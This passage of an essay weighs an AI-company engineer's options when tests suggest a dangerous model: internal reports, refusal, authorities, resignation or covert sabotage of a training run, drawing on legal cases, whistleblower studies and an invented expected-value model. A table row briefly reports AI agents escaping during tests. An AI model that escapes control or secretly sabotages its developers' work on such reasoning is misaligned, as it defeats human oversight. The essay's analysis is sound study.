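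OpenAI's staff persuaded it not to release models with "Critical" risks. The people who lose their access after an act of sabotage include those who might have won the next such argument. A defender of sabotage could say that access is of little use to safety staff if the company ignores what they find, but this would be a fair point only about a company that always ignored them.

### Criminal and civil liability

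In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An interrupted training run would almost certainly exceed that sum. Permission to use the system is not a defence. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT worker who had deleted his employer's files, although he was allowed to delete files as part of his job. In 2025 a court sentenced the software developer Davis Lu to four years in prison for planting code that locked colleagues out of his employer's systems.

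Britain's Computer Misuse Act also allows up to ten years in prison for unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer. Chinese law makes it a crime to damage computer systems, with sentences of more than five years in the most serious cases. The court treated Tian's conduct as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*.

A company can also sue the engineer for the damage, claiming that she broke her contract and her duty of loyalty. Repeating part of a frontier training run can cost many millions of dollars, so even a partial award could ruin her. If a criminal court convicts her, it can also order her to repay the company.

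She could argue necessity, the legal counterpart of the moral argument. American federal courts generally require a defendant to show that she chose the lesser evil to prevent imminent harm, that she reasonably expected her act to prevent it, and that she had no legal alternative. A prosecutor would ask why she hadn't gone to the Attorney General or a newspaper, and how she knew that a partly trained model was about to hurt anyone. Brun would have had good answers to such questions, but an engineer with a few alarming test runs probably wouldn't.

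## What each option achieved and what it cost

An engineer deciding what to do about her logs can look at how the options worked out for other people. The table lists the main cases, ordered roughly from most open to most secret. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence or it is too early to tell.

| Case | Option | Was the belief right? | What changed | Cost to the person | Cost to others | Could it be undone? |
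|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers, 1986 | Internal objection to a launch | Yes | Nothing; NASA launched | Lost post and shunning, after two of them testified | None known | Yes |
| David Lochridge, 2018 | Internal report, then complaint to OSHA | Mostly; a later hull failed | Nothing before the implosion | His job; a lawsuit | None known | Yes; he withdrew the complaint |
| Tony Nissen, 2019 | Open delay | Yes | OceanGate found a crack and scrapped the hull | His job | A postponed expedition | Yes, apart from lost time |
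| William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI | Internal objection | Unknown | A commitment not to release models with unreduced "Critical" risks | None known | None known | Yes |
| Two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | Internal report | Probably; agents later escaped during tests | Nothing, by their account | Unknown | None known | Yes |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Internal report to the board | Unknown | Unknown | His job and nearly $1 million in equity; OpenAI denies the link | None known | Yes |
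| James Franck and Leo Szilard, 1945 | Report and petition inside the government | Partly; an arms race followed | Nothing before Hiroshima | Lost careers in weapons work for some signatories | None known | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Public letter | Unknown | Visible agreement across rival companies | None known | None known | In part |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | Petition, then public resignation | A moral dispute that events can't settle | Google made the deal anyway | His job | None known | Petition yes, resignation no |
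| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Public resignation | Unknown | OpenAI dropped its exit terms | Risked about $2 million, but seems to have kept it | None known | No |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Public resignation | Unknown | Wide attention, no lasting slowdown | His job and unvested equity | Unknown | No |
| Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | Silent resignation | Yes; Germany was not building a bomb | Nothing in the project | His papers; exclusion from the US until 1964 | None known | Hardly |
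| Werner Heisenberg, 1939–45 | Alleged covert slowdown | Unknown | Probably nothing | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jomar Brun, 1940–42 | Sabotage of production | Partly; Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942 | Some lost production | Exile | Unknown | In part |
| Knut Haukelid and Alf Larsen, 1944 | Sabotage of a ferry | Mostly not; the cargo could not have led to a bomb | Perhaps no working reactor | Flight to Sweden | About 18 deaths | No |
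| Tian Keyu, 2024 | Sabotage, which he partly admits | Unknown; a workplace grievance | Lost computing time for a colleague | His job, his wages and a lawsuit | Months of colleagues' work, by their account | In part |

The objectors at Thiokol and OceanGate were right about the danger but mostly lost. Nissen did better because Rush, for a while, wanted his approval. Kokotajlo and Saunders also got results, but they asked for new exit papers and a promise about models OpenAI had not yet built, which were small concessions for the company at the time. Nobody in the table stopped a rocket launch, a bombing or a frontier training run.

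These cases aren't a fair sample, though. Challenger and Titan are famous because people died. If the managers had listened, few outsiders would have heard of Boisjoly or Lochridge, and few would know about Saunders's success if he hadn't written about it. The table probably makes objections look less effective than they are. It probably also makes objectors look more reliable than they are, since engineers who delay a safe launch for nothing rarely get written about. The open options also seem to put little burden on other people, partly because most of them failed. Heeding a warning that turns out to be wrong can be expensive.

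### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers a broader set of cases. Beri and Baker chose 30 whistleblowers at random from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They relied on interviews, news reports and some academic work, and gave a range where these sources were unclear.

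Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment and unjust dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, one of those who gained, received $2.5 million after taking on the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, but she had never worked for the company, so it could not fire her.

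Half of the 30 made their first report inside their organisation and half outside it. At least 83% made their last report to an outsider, presumably because many had given up on their managers. But the vast majority of employees with a concern only ever raise it internally, according to PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story*, which draws on calls to a British advice line.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their lists favour famous cases and include only whistleblowers who succeeded. They seem to define success loosely, because Lochridge is one of the 30 and his complaint changed nothing before Titan imploded. A sample without failures can't show how often whistleblowing works, or whether reporting outside the organisation works better than reporting inside it. The sample may also distort the retaliation figure, since retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. Surveys of ordinary employees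 give a lower figure. Jaeger reports in the trade press that in both 2020 and 2023, 46% of employees worldwide who had reported misconduct told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative that they had experienced retaliation.

Only about a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, and in four-fifths of the 30 the wrongdoing was still going on when somebody reported it. Few of the whistleblowers were in the position of an engineer making a prediction about a model that does not exist yet.

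There is better evidence that reports to a regulator can prevent harm. Heese and Leonelli (2025) found in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that additional employee tips to OSHA, the agency that received Lochridge's complaint, led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. This suggests that Lochridge was unlucky, but it is weaker evidence that a report from the engineer would work, because OSHA can inspect a workplace and fine the employer, while the official who reads her logs may have no power over a training run.

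### What people predict and what they do

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested many people's belief that they would speak up whatever the risk. At VU University in Amsterdam, an experimenter asked each of 149 students to name a few fellow students. He then described an earlier study in Rome in which people in complete isolation had panicked and hallucinated, and said he had carried on even when two of them asked him to stop. The Rome study was fictitious, but the students believed him. He said he wanted to repeat it in Amsterdam, and asked each student to write a message persuading the students they had named to take part. The message had to use words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leave out the dangers.

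The experimenter then left each student alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and a stack of forms for reporting the study to the university's research committee. Of the 149 students, 114 wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study. Nine of those 14 also wrote the message.

The researchers also described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Of these, 64.5% said they would report the study, and only 3.6% said they would write the message and do nothing more. They thought the average student would be more likely to go along with the experimenter, but still expected only 18.8% to do so.

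Cowardice doesn't explain all of this very large gap. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that some students who refused to write stopped paying attention to their surroundings and never considered the reporting forms. The students also had only minutes to think and little to lose, whereas an engineer may have months to decide and a career at stake. Personality tests didn't distinguish those who reported from those who complied, but only 14 people reported, which is too few to rule out a difference.

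Other research supports the general finding. Philip Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults to read an account of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 65% of participants gave a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. According to Neuroscience News, the readers predicted much less obedience than Milgram found and thought they would be more defiant than the average person.

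An engineer should therefore be sceptical if she tells herself that she would certainly speak up if things got worse, and equally sceptical of colleagues who say the same. It would help to learn before a crisis who accepts reports and how to submit them, since some of the students in Amsterdam apparently overlooked a mailbox in the same room.

### Income and health

Studies of what whistleblowers lose have quite different results, largely because their samples differ. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, surveyed 92 people, mostly American or British, who had left their role after disclosing wrongdoing. Employers had dismissed 63% of them. Of the 60 who gave details of their pay, 40 earned less than before, nine the same and 11 more. (The report once gives 67% as the average fall in pay, but this seems to be the share of people whose pay fell.) Those who had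 been out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. Ten of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs had spent more than £100,000.

Kenny and colleagues found many of these whistleblowers through support groups. They think this makes their figures too low, because their respondents had more help than most whistleblowers. The figures could just as easily be too high, since a whistleblower who soon finds a good job has little reason to contact a support group.

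*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found smaller losses. It studied up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue firms for defrauding the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. More than a third said the firm had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. But the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year. Of 89 whose careers the researchers could trace online, 52% moved to an equal or better job. Up to ten years later, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues from the same firm, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

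These income figures are imprecise because the researchers couldn't see anyone's pay and instead used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half her salary but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing.

The whistleblowers could also expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than twenty years of the estimated loss. An engineer who reports a lawful danger will get no comparable reward. Her losses may also depend on her seniority. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, reports that rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs, while middle and senior managers seemed to suffer little.

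The effects on health can be serious. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) found that 85% of 27 Dutch whistleblowers had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, which covered problems such as anxiety, depression and poor sleep. "Severe" here means scoring as high as the worst-off fifth of the population. If the scales were unrelated, about two-thirds of ordinary people would score that high on at least one, so the 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds.

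More worryingly, 48% of the whistleblowers scored as high on at least one scale as the worst-off 5% of the population, a level that suggests a mental disorder. On a separate measure of general mental health, 44% had very severe problems, compared with 7% of people of similar age, sex, education and family situation. The sample was tiny and came from two bodies that advise whistleblowers, and nobody had measured their health before they spoke up. But those who had reported more than four years earlier were doing no better than the rest, so the problems seem to last.

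Fear of losing their jobs deters employees from complaining. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* used changes in unemployment benefits to estimate that a law preventing all job losses from retaliation would increase complaints by 36.9%. Higher benefits also led to more violations being found and more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all frivolous.

All these studies cover people who reported something or had the chance to. They don't count covert slowdowns or sabotage, which would be hard to survey because anyone who got away with it has a good reason to stay silent. Most publicly known saboteurs were caught by an employer or honoured by the winning side in a war. An engineer can use imperfect figures to estimate her chances as a whistleblower, but she would mostly be guessing about sabotage.

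### A worked example

Suppose the engineer believes the next version of her company's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented. If she reports her logs, there is a 20% chance that managers listen to her and halve the risk to 5%. On average, reporting therefore removes 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point of risk.

If she sabotages the training run instead, she has a 30% chance of succeeding and cutting the risk from 10% to 9%. There is a 70% chance that the company discovers what she did and stops trusting its safety staff, which raises the risk to 11%. On average, the sabotage changes the risk by −0.3 + 0.7 = +0.4 percentage points, so it makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. If success would halve the risk to 5%, the average change would be −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8 points, and the sabotage would make a catastrophe less likely.

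Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different answers:

| Option and assumptions | Average change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Report, 20% chance that managers heed it | −1.0 |
| Report, 10% chance that managers heed it | −0.5 |
| Report, 20% chance that managers heed it and 40% chance that it backfires | −0.6 |
| Sabotage, 30% chance of success, which cuts the risk by a tenth | +0.4 |
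| Sabotage, 30% chance of success, which halves the risk | −0.8 |
| Sabotage, 40% chance of success, which halves the risk | −1.4 |
| Sabotage, 30% chance of success, which halves the risk, but discovery raises it by a fifth | −0.1 |

The initial 10% risk doesn't affect which option is better, because each option in the example changes the risk by a fixed fraction. If the risk were 1%, the report would remove 0.1 percentage points and the less effective sabotage would add 0.04. An engineer who grows more afraid of the model therefore has a stronger reason to act, but no more reason to choose sabotage over a report.

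How much a successful sabotage achieves matters far more. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth, it can't beat the report, because even a saboteur certain to succeed would remove 1 point, the same as the report does on average. If success halves the risk, sabotage matches the report once it has a one-in-three chance of working. That is a lot to expect, though. Managers who heed a report can improve the safeguards, while a damaged training run mostly gives them a delay, which reduces the risk only if somebody uses it well.

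The example also overstates the benefit of reporting if it assumes that an ignored report does no harm. OceanGate responded to Lochridge's report by firing him, which left one fewer person to object. To account for this, the table includes a 40% chance that the company shuts the engineer out of testing and the risk rises by a tenth. Reporting then lowers the risk by only 0.6 points, less than the more effective sabotage does.

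### Why she will estimate these numbers badly

The whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied said their firms had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. If the engineer's chance of being heeded were 6%, her report would remove 0.3 points, and if it were 30%, the report would remove 1.5. Neither figure fits her case well. The 6% is probably too low for internal reports in general, because employees whose managers investigate properly seldom need to sue, and firms may settle a fraud case for reasons unrelated to safety.

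Her chance of escaping discovery is even harder to judge. She can't practise, and asking a colleague how closely the company watches its training runs would arouse suspicion. She also has to guess what managers would do if they found out, how quickly they could repair the damage, and whether a rival would catch up in the meantime.

Her feelings are likely to bias these guesses. If her manager has just dismissed her concerns, she may decide that nobody will ever listen and that only drastic action is left. If she is afraid of losing her job, she may also decide that nobody will listen, and take that as a reason to keep quiet. If any of several people could damage the run, whoever goes ahead has probably overestimated the benefit, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

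She can partly correct for this by working out what would have to be true for sabotage to be better than reporting, and asking whether she would believe it if a colleague claimed it. She can also write down her estimates before she speaks to her manager, so she notices if they change only because the conversation went badly.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes only the risk of catastrophe. It leaves out the engineer's salary and health, which she may reasonably care about, and the interests of everyone her act would affect. It also leaves out her promises, other people's rights and the trust between colleagues.

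The calculation includes broken trust only if the company discovers the sabotage, but secretly ruining colleagues' work wrongs them even if they never find out. A report may also break a promise of confidentiality.

The rights of the people put at risk complicate any weighing of expected harms and benefits, both for sabotage and for the project it targets. The passengers on the Norwegian ferry could have objected to the bomb however good the odds looked to the saboteurs, and people who never agreed to a 10% risk of catastrophe can object to the company that imposes it on them.

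The engineer's promises and her colleagues' rights matter in themselves, and they also give her some protection against acting on a badly wrong calculation. Sabotage is slightly harmful under one plausible set of guesses and better than a report under another, and she can't check which set is right. A consequentialist could reply that promises and rights should be weighed in the calculation too, and if she really knew the numbers, this would be very hard to resist. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, removing 0.8 percentage points of risk saves 64 million lives on average, and a promise to an employer can hardly outweigh that.

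### Which options to try first

It makes sense for the engineer to begin with steps she can undo, because they may show her that she is mistaken. Suppose there is an even chance that a fault in her test caused the alarming runs. A colleague who checks the logs might find it in an afternoon, leaving her only a little embarrassed. If the fault came to light after she had damaged the training run or publicly denounced the company, she would have done so over a danger that did not exist.

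Starting with these steps also keeps the others available. If her managers ignore her, she can still write to the state Attorney General. If that letter would have a 10% chance of halving the risk, reporting internally first and writing only if that fails removes 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 percentage points of risk on average, more than either report would alone. If she began with sabotage and the company caught her, officials would have little reason to trust her logs, and she would probably lose the benefit of both reports.

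For most engineers, a sensible order would be:

1. Ask a trusted colleague with access to the same logs to look for mistakes.
2. Report the danger in writing, to the manager and then to the safety committee or the board.
3. Openly refuse to prepare the run, or withhold approval if the company's rules require it.
4. Report to a public authority that the law allows her to approach.
5. Resign and explain why, without giving away information that would help someone build or steal a dangerous model.

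Resignation comes late in the sequence because it ends the engineer's access and may weaken her legal position. If her own work makes the models more powerful, she has a reason to stop that work sooner. She can go to the authorities earlier if she has good evidence that managers would destroy the logs or punish her before anyone read them, because reporting internally would warn the company. OceanGate fired Lochridge within five days of his internal report.

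### When there is little time left

A deadline can change the result. If the next training run starts in three days, the chance that managers act on the engineer's report might fall from 20% to 5%, and reporting would lower the risk by only 0.25 points. Sabotage would then look better under the more generous assumptions.

Before she accepts this, she should check what becomes irreversible in three days. A company can usually stop a training run halfway and delete the result. The dangerous step may come later, such as when staff let the finished model work on the company's own computers with little supervision. If so, she has more time than she thought, and she should name that step in her report.

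She can also ask for the run to be postponed for a week while someone repeats her tests. A manager who would never cancel the run might agree to that, and a week may be enough to settle whether the logs are sound. She can also take several steps openly at once, by reporting to the board, refusing to prepare the run and, where the law allows it, writing to the authorities. Managers then have less chance to correct her before outsiders hear of the danger, but they can still respond.

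Even with only one evening to act, the Challenger engineers had an open option they didn't use. Boisjoly could have taken a few seconds to speak up when NASA asked for objections at the end of the call, though it might not have worked.

An engineer can also run out of time while following the right order. Her manager may promise to look into the logs, then arrange a meeting and postpone it, perhaps innocently, until the run has begun. She should decide at the start how long she will wait for each answer, and leave enough time for the next step to work.
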